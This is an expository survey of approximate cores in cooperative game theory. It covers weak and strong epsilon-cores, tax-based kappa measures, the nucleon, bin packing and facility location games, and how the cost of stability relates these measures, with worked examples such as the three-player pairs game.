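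In large games, a fair division can also be nearly stable. The Shapley value pays each player the average of what they add to the group over all the orders in which players could join. This division need not be in the core, even when the core is not empty. In *Large Games* (1987), Wooders and Zame proved that for a broad class of large games the Shapley value lies in the epsilon-core for a small epsilon. Part of their argument is that in such games the power to improve on a division is concentrated in small coalitions.

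### When large numbers do not help

Adding players does not lower the smallest weak epsilon if only large groups can earn anything. Kovalenkov and Wooders consider votes that need a two-thirds majority. There are 3m players, any coalition of at least 2m earns 2m, and smaller coalitions earn nothing. An equal split gives everyone 2/3, while a coalition of 2m could earn 1 per member, so the smallest weak epsilon is 1/3 for any m. No other division lowers it, because the 2m worst-paid players never get more than 2/3 on average. The payoff per head never exceeds 1, but no small group can earn anything, so β stays large.

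The limit on payoffs also matters. In another of their examples, there are 2m + 1 players and any pair earns 2m, so the reward for working in a pair grows with the population. If all the players split the total equally, each pair gets 2m/(2m + 1) less than it could earn by itself. The shortfall per member is m/(2m + 1), which rises from 1/3 towards 1/2 as m grows. In a large population, the leftover player reduces the others' earnings by only a small fraction, but those earnings grow so fast that the reduction in money does not shrink.

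Adding players also fails to reduce the smallest weak epsilon if the new players cannot work with the old ones, so ten separate trios have the same value as one. If instead any two of the 30 players can pair up, they form 15 pairs, everyone gets 1/2, and the core is non-empty. The theorems for replicated markets assume a player can work equally well with any copy of a partner.

### Do similar players get similar payoffs?

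In a competitive market, identical sellers get the same price. Approximate cores should have a similar property if they are to stand in for market outcomes. *Large Games and Economies with Effective Small Groups* (Wooders 1994) surveys such results. With infinitely many players and groups of limited size, the core is non-empty and consists of exactly the payoffs that market prices would produce.

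With finitely many players and free transfers, a weak epsilon-core can include very unequal divisions. In the pairs game with 1,000 players, everyone gets 1/2 in the core. If 999 of them each give 0.001 to the last player, that player has 1.499. No coalition is short by more than 0.001 per member, so this division is in the weak epsilon-core for an epsilon of 0.001. It is in the strong epsilon-core only if epsilon is at least 0.998, because 998 of the donors could leave together and gain that amount in total.

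Kovalenkov and Wooders (2001), in *Epsilon Cores of Games with Limited Side Payments*, found that this inequality disappears if money can move only within small groups. Consider a marriage market with equal numbers of identical men and identical women, in which each couple has 1 to share and cannot pay other couples. If one man got over 2ε less than another, he could offer the other man's wife over ε more than she has now and still gain more than ε himself. So in the weak epsilon-core, no two men's payoffs differ by more than 2ε, however many couples there are. For any type with more than B players, the general bound is 2B(ε + δ + β)/q, where q is the rate at which a player can pass payoff to another within a group.

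In *Laws of Scarcity for a Finite Game*, Kovalenkov and Wooders study what happens when one type of player becomes more common, assuming that all players of a type get the same payoff. They show that adding players of one type can raise that type's payoff by at most the total tolerance (ε + δ + β) times the sum of the population sizes before and after, divided by the number of players added. Suppose 100 medical interns of one type join a market of 1,000 hospitals and interns. The bound is then (1,000 + 1,100) / 100 = 21 times the total tolerance, so with a total tolerance of 0.01, the payoff of that type of intern could still rise by up to 0.21. The bound is therefore informative only when the tolerance is very small or the change in numbers is large.

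### The pairs game with n players

In the pairs game, n players form pairs that each earn 1, so a coalition of k players earns k/2 if k is even and (k − 1)/2 if k is odd. If n is even, giving everyone 1/2 is a core allocation. If n is odd and at least 3, one player is left over, the group earns only (n − 1)/2, and the core is empty however large n is.

Kovalenkov and Wooders (1997), in *Approximate cores of games and economies with clubs*, explain the approximation in two steps. First, one player is left out, and the remaining n − 1 have a core in which each gets 1/2. Then each of them contributes a little to compensate the player left out. For everyone to get the same share, (n − 1)/(2n), each of the others must give up 1/(2n).

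At this equal split, a coalition with an even number k of members is short by

k/2 − k(n − 1)/(2n) = k/(2n).

A coalition with an even number of members falls short by 1/(2n) per member, whether it has two members or n − 1. Coalitions with an odd number of members are never short. The smallest weak epsilon is therefore at most 1/(2n), and the smallest strong epsilon is at most the total shortfall of the largest even coalition, (n − 1)/(2n).

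No other division does better. Each of the n coalitions that leave out one player could earn (n − 1)/2, so their worths add up to n(n − 1)/2. Their payoffs add up to only (n − 1)²/2, because each player belongs to n − 1 of them. The shortfalls therefore total (n − 1)/2 and average (n − 1)/(2n), so at least one coalition falls short by that much or more. Dividing by its n − 1 members gives 1/(2n) for the weak version. The formula in *Advances in the Theory of Large Cooperative Games*, with T = 1, C = 1/2 and B = 2, also gives 1/(2n), so the guarantee is exact in this game.

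| Players | Shortfall of a pair | Smallest weak epsilon | Smallest strong epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| 11 | 0.091 | 0.045 | 0.455 |
| 101 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 1,001 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.4995 |

As the group grows, the weak epsilon falls and the strong one rises, because the weak one is each player's contribution to the leftover player and the strong one is the sum of those contributions. The total contribution never exceeds 1/2, so each player in a large group contributes very little. But the other n − 1 players can always earn the whole group's total without the leftover player, so they save that player's entire share by leaving together. Under the strong condition, no player can get more than epsilon, since anyone could be the one left out. Shares are close to 1/2 in a large group, so epsilon must be close to 1/2 too.

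Growth therefore removes the instability if organising a departure has a cost for each member who leaves. If that cost is 0.01 per member, no coalition gains by leaving an equal split once there are more than 50 players. If a departure instead has a flat cost of 0.1, coalitions with more than a fifth of the players can still gain. In a group of 1,001, such a coalition needs at least 202 people.

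## Measuring the incentive as a share of a coalition's worth, 1986 to 2016

Some costs of leaving grow with the leavers' earnings. An agent may take a commission on their income, or a contract may entitle the remaining players to a percentage of it. If leaving costs a coalition a tenth of its earnings, it has no reason to leave as long as staying gives it at least 90 percent of its worth, whatever its size. Kappa measures the incentive to leave as a share of a coalition's worth, an approach game theorists arrived at by thinking about taxes.

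### A tax on breakaway coalitions

Tijs and Driessen (1986), in *Extensions of solution concepts by means of multiplicative ε-tax games*, put a tax on every coalition except the grand coalition. The tax is proportional to what the members gain by joining forces, which is the coalition's worth minus what they could earn separately. At a rate of ε, a coalition keeps

v(S) − ε·(v(S) − sum of v({i}) over the members i of S).

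They looked for the lowest tax rate at which the taxed game has a core, and used that core to extend the concept to games without one. In the pairs game, any two of three players earn 1, and all three together also earn 1. At tax rate ε, a pair keeps 1 − ε. The equal split gives each pair 2/3, so the lowest rate is 1/3.

Faigle and Kern (1993), in *On some approximately balanced combinatorial cooperative games*, taxed the whole worth instead, so that every coalition other than N keeps (1 − ε)·v(S). Faigle and colleagues point out that the two taxes are the same if no player can earn anything alone, as in the pairs game. They differ when players can, because only the 1986 tax exempts single players. For example, the two firms could earn 2 and 1,000 separately but only 1,000 after a forced merger. No rate of the 1986 tax gives this game a core, since the firms would still keep 1,002 between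 them by separating. Under the 1993 tax, a rate of 0.2 percent is enough, but the firms together then get slightly less than they could earn separately.

If the tax works, no coalition leaves, so nobody pays it. Zick, Polukarov and Jennings (2013), in *Taxation and Stability in Cooperative Games*, describe it as a way for an outside party to stabilise a game by weakening the smaller coalitions. The alternative is a subsidy to the grand coalition, which someone has to pay. They also warn against taxing more than necessary, and because a single rate applies even to coalitions that would have stayed anyway, they look for the smallest total tax when each coalition can have its own rate.

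### Kappa for one division and for a whole game

Kappa is the share of its worth that a coalition keeps under the 1993 tax, so κ = 1 − ε. The kappa-approximate core consists of the allocations that satisfy

x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ κ·v(S) for every coalition S.

For an allocation x, kappa(x) is the smallest ratio x(S)/v(S) over all coalitions S with positive worth. For a game, kappa* is the largest kappa(x) over all allocations. Both definitions assume that no coalition has a negative worth and no player gets a negative payment. Neither number can exceed 1, because the grand coalition's ratio is always 1. An allocation x is in the core exactly when kappa(x) equals 1.

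In the pairs game, kappa* is 2/3, and only the equal split reaches it. If one player takes everything, kappa(x) is 0, because the other two get nothing and could earn 1 together.

Since x(S) ≥ κ·v(S), leaving multiplies a coalition's total payment by at most 1/κ. At a kappa of 2/3 the total can grow by at most half, and at 0.9 by at most a ninth. A single member's payment can grow by more than that. In the equal split of the pairs game, players 1 and 2 hold 1/3 each, and if they leave together they could give player 1 the whole gain, which doubles that player's payment. But the members' payments cannot all grow by more than a factor of 1/κ, because then their total would too.

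Other papers express the same measure differently. *On the Approximate Core and Nucleon of Flow Games with Public Arcs* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses an epsilon that is zero or negative and equals κ − 1. *Full characterization of core for nonlinear optimization games* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) requires every coalition to get its full worth but lets the payments add up to as much as γ·v(N). Dividing these payments by γ brings the total back to v(N) and leaves each coalition with at least 1/γ of its worth, so κ is 1/γ.

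| Source | Symbol | Conversion | Best value in the pairs game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faigle and Kern | ε, a tax rate | κ = 1 − ε | 1/3 |
| Faigle and colleagues | α | κ = α, if α is at most 1 | 2/3 |
| Liu and colleagues | ε, a relative excess | κ = 1 + ε | −1/3 |
| Du and colleagues | γ | κ = 1/γ | 3/2 |

### How large kappa can be

Balanced weights determine kappa*, just as they determine whether a game has a core. Let B be the largest sum of w(S)·v(S) that such weights can produce. By the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, the core is non-empty exactly when B equals v(N). For games without negative worths, the general formula is

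κ* = v(N)/B.

*Bin Packing Games* (Qiu, 2010) gives the equivalent statement for taxes, which goes back to Faigle and Kern. A tax rate of ε is enough exactly when (1 − ε) times every balanced sum is at most v(N).

Kappa cannot be larger, by the same argument as in the Bondareva–Shapley theorem. Multiplying each condition x(S) ≥ κ·v(S) by the weight of S in B and adding the results gives v(N) ≥ κ·B.

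A share of v(N)/B is possible. If payments don't have to add up to v(N), the smallest total that gives every coalition its full worth is B, by linear programming duality. Multiplying each of those payments by v(N)/B makes them add up to v(N) and still gives every coalition at least v(N)/B of its worth.

The second half of the proof also shows how to compute an allocation that maximises kappa. In the earlier game with 42 to divide, where the pairs could earn 20, 30 and 40, payments of 5, 15 and 25 give each pair exactly its worth and total 45. Kappa* is therefore 42/45, or about 0.93, and scaling the payments by this factor gives 4.67, 14 and 23.33. The nucleolus of this game, (4, 14, 24), leaves each pair 2 short, and that shortfall is a tenth of the weakest pair's worth but only a twentieth of the strongest pair's. Compared with the nucleolus, maximising kappa therefore moves 0.67 from player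 3 to player 1.

When n players can work in any pairs and n is odd, the group earns (n − 1)/2 but would need at least n/2 to satisfy everybody. Kappa* is the ratio of the two, 1 − 1/n, which is 0.67 for three players, 0.91 for 11 and 0.99 for 101. The strong epsilon rises towards 1/2 as n grows, because it adds up the small losses of a large coalition. Kappa measures that sum relative to the coalition's worth, which grows much faster. In ten separate trios, the loss and the worth are both ten times those of one trio, so kappa* stays at 2/3 while the strong epsilon is ten times larger.

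Adding players does not always reduce the incentive to leave. In a vote that needs a two-thirds majority, where all 3m players together can earn 2m and any 2m of them can earn the same amount, kappa* is 2/3 for every m.

### Whole-number plans and fractional plans

B involves every coalition, but in many games a much smaller problem gives the same answer. Suppose a coalition earns money through activities, each of which has a fixed value and needs certain players full-time. In a market the activities are trades, and in the pairs game they are two-person jobs. A coalition's worth is the highest total value of activities its members can carry out with each player taking part in at most one.

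Finding that total is a whole-number problem, since each activity either happens or does not. If activities can run part-time, the problem becomes a linear programme, and its best value F can be higher. In the pairs game F is 1.5, because all three jobs can run half-time.

F always equals B, for the same reason that it is enough to check single pairs and single traders in the assignment game. Payments that give the players in every activity at least its value, and nobody less than 0, also give every coalition at least its worth. The smallest total payment is therefore the same under both sets of conditions. By duality it is B in one problem and F in the other, so

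κ* = (value of the best whole-number plan) / (value of the best fractional plan).

In optimisation this ratio is called the integrality gap, and it measures how much value is lost by ruling out fractional solutions. A bound on the gap for a class of problems therefore also bounds how stable the corresponding games can be made. For example, the ratio is at least 2/3 when any two players can pair up.

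A kappa* of 1 means the two plans are worth the same. Xiaotie Deng, Toshihide Ibaraki and Hiroshi Nagamochi proved in 1999 that games of this kind have a core exactly when the linear programme has an optimal solution in whole numbers. Vazirani adds that the core then consists of the solutions of the dual programme, as Shapley and Shubik had found for the assignment game.

Vazirani also remarked in 2023 that nobody had found an upper bound on the shortfalls in the least core for any standard family of games. Doubling every worth doubles every shortfall, so a bound in money would have to depend on the sums involved, while a guaranteed ratio holds at any scale.

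Du and colleagues extended the result to games in which activities interfere with one another, so a plan's value is no longer the sum of its activities' values. They require that a plan never earn more than its activities would earn separately. They value the fractional plan by adding up those separate values, ignoring interference. Kappa* is again the value of the real plan divided by that of the fractional one.

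One of their examples is the maximum cut game. The players are points in a network, and a coalition selects some of its members and earns the number of links between the selected points and all other points in the network. If two points share one link, each can earn 1 alone, and together they still earn only 1, so kappa* is 1/2. If 100 points are all linked to one another, each can earn 99 alone. The whole group does best by selecting half the points, which earns 2,500, so kappa* is 2,500/9,900, or about 0.25.

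Kappa* never falls below 1/4 in these games because a random selection earns half of all links on average, while the players' separate earnings count every link twice. Such a low value reflects how the game defines worth more than it reflects bargaining, since players who act alone all get credit for the same links. A tax of nearly 75 percent would keep the 100 points together, even though they have no reason to be together.

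### Packing bins and planning tours

Faigle and Kern introduced bin packing games in 1993 and derived bounds for them. The players are k bins, each with a capacity of 1, and items of various sizes. A coalition earns the total size of the items it can fit into its own bins. The players could be lorry owners and senders whose goods cannot be split between lorries.

An example based on one in Qiu's thesis has two bins, three items of size 0.5 and one of size 0.51. The best packing puts two of the equal items in one bin and the largest item in the other, for a total of 1.51. A fractional plan can pack each of the three pairs of equal items half the time, which fills one and a half bins, and use the remaining half for the largest item, for a total of 1.5 + 0.255 = 1.755. Kappa* is 1.51/1.755, or about 0.86, so the lowest sufficient tax is 14 percent.

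The division that achieves this gives about 0.44 to each bin and 0.21 to each of the three equal items. The largest item gets nothing, even though it is packed and one of the others is left out. The fractional plan uses the largest item only half the time, so the constraint on that item is slack and its dual variable is zero.

If the fourth item were also 0.5, everything would fit and kappa* would be 1. As its size approaches 0.5 from above, kappa* approaches 6/7, so a tiny change in one item's size can lower kappa* by a seventh. No tax rate below 1/7 is enough for every game of this kind.

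A rate of 1/2 is always enough to make the approximate core nonempty. If the best packing leaves an item out, every bin must be at least half full, because otherwise the packing could be improved by adding the item to the emptiest bin or swapping it for that bin's contents. The group then earns at least k/2 from its k bins, and no fractional plan earns more than k. If the best packing includes every item, no fractional plan can beat it.

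Gerhard Woeginger lowered the rate to 1/3 in 1995. Kuipers (1998), in *Bin packing games*, showed that the exact rate is 1/7 for games where all items are larger than 1/3. Kern and Qiu (2012), in *Integrality gap analysis for bin packing games*, proved the 1/3 bound again by comparing whole-number and fractional packings. They also improved on it slightly, refuting a claim from 2000 that 1/3 was the best possible, and conjectured that 1/7 is enough for all items. In 2013 they proved that 1/4 always suffices, so kappa* is at least 3/4. They returned to the subject in *Approximate core allocations and integrality gap for the bin packing game* (2016). The guarantees are weaker if the bins have different capacities. Kern and Qiu (2014), in *Note on non-uniform bin packing games*, showed that a rate of 1/2 always suffices in that case, or 5/12 if all items are larger than 1/3.

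These worst cases are small games. Faigle and Kern (1998), in *Approximate core allocation for binpacking games*, proved that any positive tax rate is enough once there are enough bins. Woeginger conjectured that the fractional plan is worth at most a constant more than the best packing, however many bins there are. The largest difference that Qiu found in computer experiments was 1/4, and in the example above it is 0.245. If the conjecture holds, Faigle and Kern's result may have a simpler explanation, because a loss no larger than that constant is spread over an ever larger total, as with the leftover player in a large pairs game.

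Faigle and Kern's 1993 paper also covers travelling-salesman games, in which the players are cities and a coalition pays for the shortest round trip through its members. When the cities lie at random on a plane, a tax of about 6 percent is enough to give the game a core with high probability. The tax is naturally a surcharge on separate tours, so no group of cities pays more than about 1.06 times the cost of its own trip. A particular arrangement of cities could still need a higher rate.

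### The nucleon

Many allocations can share the same kappa, since it depends only on the worst-treated coalition. The nucleon, which Faigle and colleagues introduced in 1995, narrows them down by applying the method of the nucleolus to ratios instead of shortfalls. It first maximizes the smallest ratio x(S)/v(S). It then fixes the payments of the coalitions that have this ratio in every allocation that achieves the maximum, maximizes the smallest ratio among the rest, and so on. Because the grand coalition is excluded, even the smallest ratio can exceed 1 in a game with a large core.

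In the game with 42 to divide, one round is enough because all three pairs get 93 percent of their worth, which determines the payments of 4.67, 14 and 23.33. In general, a game with n players needs at most n rounds if one skips the coalitions whose payments already follow from earlier rounds.

Unlike the nucleolus, the nucleon can contain more than one division. If two players earn nothing alone and 1 together, every split without negative payments is in the nucleon, because Faigle and colleagues treat the ratio of a coalition worth 0 as infinite, whatever the coalition receives. The nucleon contains only one division if every player can earn something alone.

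In the Talmudic debt problem with an estate of 200, the only coalition with a positive worth, apart from all three creditors together, is creditors 2 and 3, who can secure 100. Their ratio of payoff to worth can be at most 2, which requires giving them the entire estate. The procedure stops there because every other coalition has a worth of 0. The nucleon therefore contains every division that gives creditor 1 nothing and splits the 200 between the other two. The Talmud and the nucleolus both give 50, 75 and 75.

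The definition refers to every coalition, so computing the nucleon quickly requires some special structure. Faigle and colleagues found a method for matching games by replacing the conditions on all coalitions with one for each pair and one for each player. Liu and colleagues did the same in 2025 for flow games, in which players own one-way links in a network and earn 1 for every separate route from a start to a destination. Some links are public, and any coalition can use them.

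In these games, kappa* is the largest number of routes that share no links, divided by the largest number that share no private links. Suppose three players each own a road to the same public bridge, which can carry one unit. Each player alone could send one unit across, and all three together can still send only one. The three routes share the bridge but no private road, so kappa* is 1/3.

Liu and colleagues find the nucleon using an observation they credit to the 1998 journal version of the nucleon paper. If the worth of the grand coalition is multiplied by some factor while all other worths stay the same, the nucleon is multiplied by the same factor. They can therefore work with an imaginary game in which the bridge carries all three units, which has a core, and then scale the payments back down. The nucleolus does not have this property. If the total in the game with 42 to divide rises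 to 45, each player's nucleolus payment rises by 1.

### Outside income, zero worths and negative worths

Kappa depends on earnings unrelated to the bargaining. Suppose each player in the pairs game has a separate income of 1, so that a single player earns 1, a pair 3 and all three 4. The equal split gives each pair 8/3, which is still 1/3 less than the pair could earn, but kappa* rises from 2/3 to 8/9. A fixed cost lowers kappa*.

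| Separate income of each player | Worth of a pair | Payment to a pair | Shortfall | Kappa* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.667 | 0.333 | 0.889 |
| 10 | 21 | 20.667 | 0.333 | 0.984 |

The players bargain over the same 1 in every row. Whether the game has become more stable depends on what a pair would lose by leaving. If it would lose a ninth of everything it earns, salaries included, then a salary of 1 each holds the group together. If it would lose only a share of what it earns jointly, the salaries make no difference. The 1986 tax works this way, since it applies only to the gain from working together, and the lowest rate that holds the group together is 1/3 in every row.

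Maximising kappa can also take money from players who have no part in the dispute. Add a fourth player to the original pairs game who earns 2 alone and contributes nothing to anyone else. The group earns 3 and B is 3.5, so kappa* is 6/7. The only division that reaches it pays the fourth player 1.71 and each of the others 0.43. The fourth player gives up 0.29 to ease a conflict among the other three, because kappa is a ratio and a loss of a seventh counts equally for everyone. Both the 1986 tax and the strong epsilon-core at its smallest epsilon would leave this player with the full 2.

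Lowering kappa makes the condition x(S) ≥ κ·v(S) easier to meet when a coalition's worth is positive, but harder when it is negative. If a coalition would lose 5 on its own, an allocation in the core can give it a loss of up to 5. At a kappa of 0.8, the limit falls to 4, so some allocations in the core may no longer qualify.

Coalitions with a worth of exactly 0 get no allowance, because κ times 0 is 0 for every κ. Coalitions with a tiny positive worth can distort the measure for a particular outcome. If two traders in a large market could earn a cent together and currently get nothing, kappa(x) is 0, even if every other coalition gets its full worth. The strong epsilon of the same outcome would be one cent.

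## Cost sharing, subsidies and how the measures are related, 2001 to 2026

A coalition has less reason to leave if departures are taxed or if the group that stays together is subsidized. The smallest subsidy that removes every coalition's reason to leave is also a measure of instability. It determines both kappa* and the smallest weak epsilon, but not the smallest strong epsilon. In cost sharing, this subsidy is the part of the total cost that stable charges cannot cover.

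### Charges that recover part of the cost

If the core of a cost game is empty, charges that give nobody a reason to leave add up to less than the full cost c(N), and someone else has to pay the rest. For a share γ between 0 and 1, the γ-core consists of the charges x that satisfy

x(S) ≤ c(S) for every coalition S, and x(N) ≥ γ·c(N).

In 2001 Kamal Jain and Vijay Vazirani relaxed the core by letting a coalition pay up to k times what it would pay alone, while the charges still recover the full cost. Dividing these charges by k gives charges in the γ-core for γ = 1/k, so the largest possible γ is the counterpart of kappa* for costs.

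Goemans and Skutella (2000), in *Cooperative Facility Location Games*, studied customers who share the cost of building facilities, such as libraries or fire stations, and of connecting to them. In one example, there are three customers and three sites. Opening a facility at any site costs 1, and each site serves a different pair of customers for free. Any one or two customers therefore need one facility, and all three need two. Each pair will pay at most 1, so all three customers will pay at most 1.5 of the total cost of 2, and the largest γ is 3/4.

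This is the pairs game in another form. Two customers who cooperate save 1 compared with building separately, and three customers also save 1, since they pay 2 instead of 3. The missing amount is 0.5 in both versions, but the ratio is 3/4 for costs and 2/3 for savings. A share-based measure thus depends on whether the game is stated in costs or savings, even when the bargaining is the same.

Goemans and Skutella proved that the most that stable charges can recover equals the value of a linear programme that allows fractions of a facility. In the example, half a facility at each site serves everyone at a cost of 1.5. The proof uses the fact that a coalition with several facilities splits into one group per facility, so charges are stable if no group would gain by building a single facility for itself. The largest γ is therefore the cost of the best fractional plan divided by the cost of the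 best plan using whole facilities. *Approximate Core Allocations for Edge Cover Games* (2023) similarly bounds the best ratio by the integrality gap when players share the cost of links that must reach every point of a network.

If the facilities lie along a straight railway line and connections get more expensive with distance, the core is never empty. On a circular line it can be empty, and in one example stable charges recover only 6 of a total cost of 7. When connection costs behave like distances, stable charges can always recover at least 57.6 percent of the total cost, but in some cases they cannot recover more than 68 percent. *Greedy Facility Location Algorithms Analyzed using Dual Fitting with Factor-Revealing LP* raised the guarantee to 62 percent with an algorithm whose charges never exceed 1.61 times a coalition's own cost. For arbitrary connection costs, the recoverable share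 can shrink as the number of customers grows, and with 1,023 customers it can be as low as 20 percent.

These percentages apply when the planner knows who wants the service and how much they would pay for it. If customers can lie about this, the charges need further properties. Koenemann, Leonardi and colleagues (2008), in *A group-strategyproof cost sharing mechanism for the steiner forest game*, considered players who each want a route between two points of a network and can share links. Their charges recover at least half the cost of the network they build, and no coalition pays more than its own network would cost. Nobody's charge rises when another player joins, so no group can gain by misstating what the connection is worth to its members. They also proved that charges with this last property cannot guarantee more than half the cost, even when all players simply want to be connected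 to one another. Devanur, Mihail and Vazirani, in *Strategyproof cost-sharing mechanisms for set cover and facility location games*, set charges that recover 54 percent of the cost of facilities and ensure that no single customer can gain by lying.

### The cost of stability

The same missing amount exists in games about earnings, where Yoram Bachrach and co-authors named it the cost of stability in 2009. It is the smallest outside payment to the grand coalition that makes possible an allocation in which no coalition gets less than it could earn alone. The outsider pays only if everyone stays, and the players may divide the money as they like.

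Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2018), in *Bounds on the Cost of Stabilizing a Cooperative Game*, show how a subsidy can keep a group together, using the example of three hospitals that need an X-ray machine. A machine for up to two hospitals costs $5 million, and one for all three costs $9 million. However the hospitals split the $9 million, some pair pays at least $6 million and would save money by buying the smaller machine. A $1.5 million contribution from the mayor is enough to prevent this, because each hospital then pays $2.5 million and a pair pays exactly what the smaller machine costs. A $3 million contribution, which lowers each hospital's share to $2 million, also works but is more than needed.

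In the pairs game, the cost of stability is the 1/2 that an outsider has to add to the players' 1.

Bachrach and colleagues also bound the subsidy for whole classes of games. If two separate coalitions never lose by merging, the subsidised total is at most √n times v(N), so kappa* is at least 1/√n. With three players, the bound of √3 tightens to 3/2, which makes the pairs game the least stable such game. If a coalition's worth also depends only on its size, kappa* is always above 1/2. Without the condition on merging, kappa* can fall to 1/n, as in the earlier game of three roads to one bridge.

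*Approximate Stability of Subadditive Games and Traveling Salesman Games* (Besson Niebles, Bouveret and colleagues, 2025) describes a general way to find such bounds for travelling-salesman games. The method replaces every coalition's cost with a lower one, chosen so that the new game has a core. Any core allocation of the new game is also stable in the old one, and the subsidy only has to cover the difference between the two games' total costs. The cheapest tree of links connecting all the stops costs at least half as much as the best round trip, and games about such trees always have a core, so the subsidy is at most half the cost of the trip. Alejandro Toriello and Nelson Uhan had already lowered this bound to a third in 2013 by using the fractional version of the tour problem.

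### The extended core

Camelia Bejan and Juan Camilo Gómez independently arrived at the same subsidy, also publishing in 2009. They asked which allocations of the unsubsidised total are closest to stable. Their extended core consists of the allocations that can be made stable by adding the smallest sufficient subsidy to players' payments, without lowering anyone's.

In the pairs game, the only stable payments that total 1.5 are 1/2 to each player. The extended core therefore contains every division of 1 in which nobody gets more than 1/2. These include the equal split and the division that gives two players 1/2 each and the third nothing, because the whole subsidy can go to the third player. If one player gets everything, the other two still need 1 between them, so the subsidy has to be 1 instead of 1/2.

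### One subsidy, three measures

Zou, Uetz and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Solutions for Maximizing Shareable Costs*, collected the known relations between these measures for cost games with an empty core. They carry over to games about earnings. Let D be the cost of stability. Then

κ* = v(N)/(v(N) + D), and smallest weak ε = D/n.

The smallest total that gives every coalition its full worth is B, the largest balanced sum. So D = B − v(N), and substituting this into κ* = v(N)/B gives the formula above.

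Adding ε to every payment in a weak epsilon-core allocation makes it stable, at an extra cost of nε. Conversely, subtracting D/n from every payment in the cheapest stable division leaves any coalition short of what it could earn alone by at most D/n per member.

| Measure | Pairs game | In terms of D | Divisions of 1 that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of stability | 1/2 | D | nobody gets more than 1/2 |
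| Kappa* | 2/3 | v(N)/(v(N) + D) | equal split |
| Lowest sufficient tax rate | 1/3 | D/(v(N) + D) | equal split |
| Smallest weak epsilon | 1/6 | D/n | equal split |
| Smallest strong epsilon | 1/3 | no fixed formula | equal split |

Kappa* depends on the subsidy relative to the group's earnings, and the weak epsilon is the subsidy divided by the number of players. When the pairs game grows to a larger odd number of players, kappa* rises and the weak epsilon falls, but the subsidy stays at 1/2. Ten separate trios need a total subsidy of 5, but they have the same kappa* and weak epsilon as one trio. So the three measures can rank games differently, although each can be calculated from either of the others once v(N) and n are known.

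The formula for the weak epsilon holds only if payments can be negative. Bachrach and colleagues give an example with two players. Player 1 earns 2 alone, player 2 earns nothing alone, and together they earn 1. The cost of stability is 1, and payments of 1.5 and −0.5 leave each player 0.5 short of what they earn alone, as the formula predicts. If payments can't be negative, player 1 gets at most 1 and is short by at least 1. The formula for kappa* doesn't need negative payments, because its proof scales the payments down, which never changes their sign.

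### The measures can disagree about an allocation

The equivalence concerns the best value that a game allows. It does not make the measures agree on which of two allocations is more stable. In the earlier game with 42 to divide, where the pairs could earn 20, 30 and 40, the cheapest stable payments total 45. The cost of stability is therefore 3 and the smallest weak epsilon is 1. Here are four ways to divide the 42:

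| Payments | Kappa of the allocation | Largest shortfall per member | Subsidy needed if nobody's payment falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 14, 24 | 0.90 | 1 | 3 |
| 4.67, 14, 23.33 | 0.93 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 2, 15, 25 | 0.85 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 6, 13, 23 | 0.90 | 2 | 4 |

The second row scores best on kappa, and the first scores best on the weak epsilon. The first three rows, all of which are in the extended core, have the same subsidy. The first and last rows have the same kappa, although the first is better on the other two measures.

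The allocations that maximise kappa always belong to the extended core, because dividing their payments by kappa* makes them stable and lowers nobody's payment. Bejan and Gómez showed that the allocations with the smallest weak epsilon also belong to it. The extended core is often larger than either set, so anyone judging an existing division, such as a court or a market operator, still has to choose a measure. Recent work on matching markets uses the subsidy that would stabilise a given matching.

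### Why the strong epsilon is different

Two games can have the same cost of stability, kappa* and weak epsilon but different strong epsilons. In one example, three shops each earn 0.5 alone, any two earn 0.5 in total if they merge, and all three earn 1 if they merge. The shops need 1.5 between them, so the cost of stability is 1/2, kappa* is 2/3 and the weak epsilon is 1/6, as in the pairs game. But if the three split the 1 equally, a single shop is 1/6 short of what it earns alone, and two shops together are not short. The strong epsilon is therefore 1/6, while in the pairs game it is 1/3.

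Balanced weights explain the difference. The cost of stability is the largest amount by which the sum of w(S)·v(S) can exceed v(N). The weak epsilon is this amount divided by n, whatever the weights. For the strong epsilon, the divisor is the sum of the weights, which is 3/2 for the three pairs and 3 for the three single shops.

The sum of the weights has limits, though. The sum of w(S)·|S| is always n, and a coalition other than N has between 1 and n − 1 members, which puts the sum of the weights between n/(n − 1) and n. Writing ε for the smallest strong epsilon, this gives the bounds that Bachrach and colleagues prove:

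n/(n − 1) · ε ≤ D ≤ n·ε.

The pairs game reaches the lower bound, because 3/2 times 1/3 is 1/2. The three shops reach the upper one.

If two coalitions with no members in common never lose by merging, the upper bound drops to √n·ε. In that case, one can choose the best weights so that any two coalitions with positive weight share a member. If one of these coalitions, T, has at most √n members, the weights add up to at most the size of T, because every other coalition includes a member of T. If all the coalitions have more than √n members, the weights add up to less than √n, because the sum of w(S)·|S| equals n.

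A seven-player game comes close to this limit. Seven groups of three earn 1 each, and any two of the groups have exactly one player in common. Every player belongs to three groups, so a weight of 1/3 on each group is balanced, and the weights add up to 7/3. The cost of stability is 4/3 and the strong epsilon is 4/7. Their ratio is 7/3, or about 2.33, compared with √7, or about 2.65. With many players, a small strong epsilon therefore does not imply a small subsidy.

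The strong epsilon can also be much harder to compute than the subsidy. If cooperation always raises costs, charging each player their stand-alone cost is stable, and the subsidy covers the rest. For the same games, Andreas Schulz and Uhan proved in 2010 that even approximating the smallest strong epsilon to within a factor of 17/16 is NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

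The subsidy and the strong epsilon do rise and fall together if only certain coalitions can leave. Besson Niebles and colleagues worked with an association of farmers who share a vehicle to deliver to one client. The farmers worried about paying more than they would alone and about members who cost the others more than they contribute. These worries concern only coalitions of one farmer and of all farmers but one. If only these coalitions can leave and no stable charges exist, the subsidy for n farmers is exactly n/(n − 1) times the strong epsilon, because the coalitions of n − 1 farmers determine both.

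### Games that have a core already

A game with a nonempty core needs no subsidy. For such games, Zou and colleagues measure how much the cost of the grand coalition N could rise before some smaller coalition would gain by leaving. They find the largest total charge for which no coalition other than N pays more than its own cost, without requiring the total to equal c(N). This total is the highest value c(N) could take without emptying the core, and its excess over the actual c(N) is the largest tax the joint project can bear.

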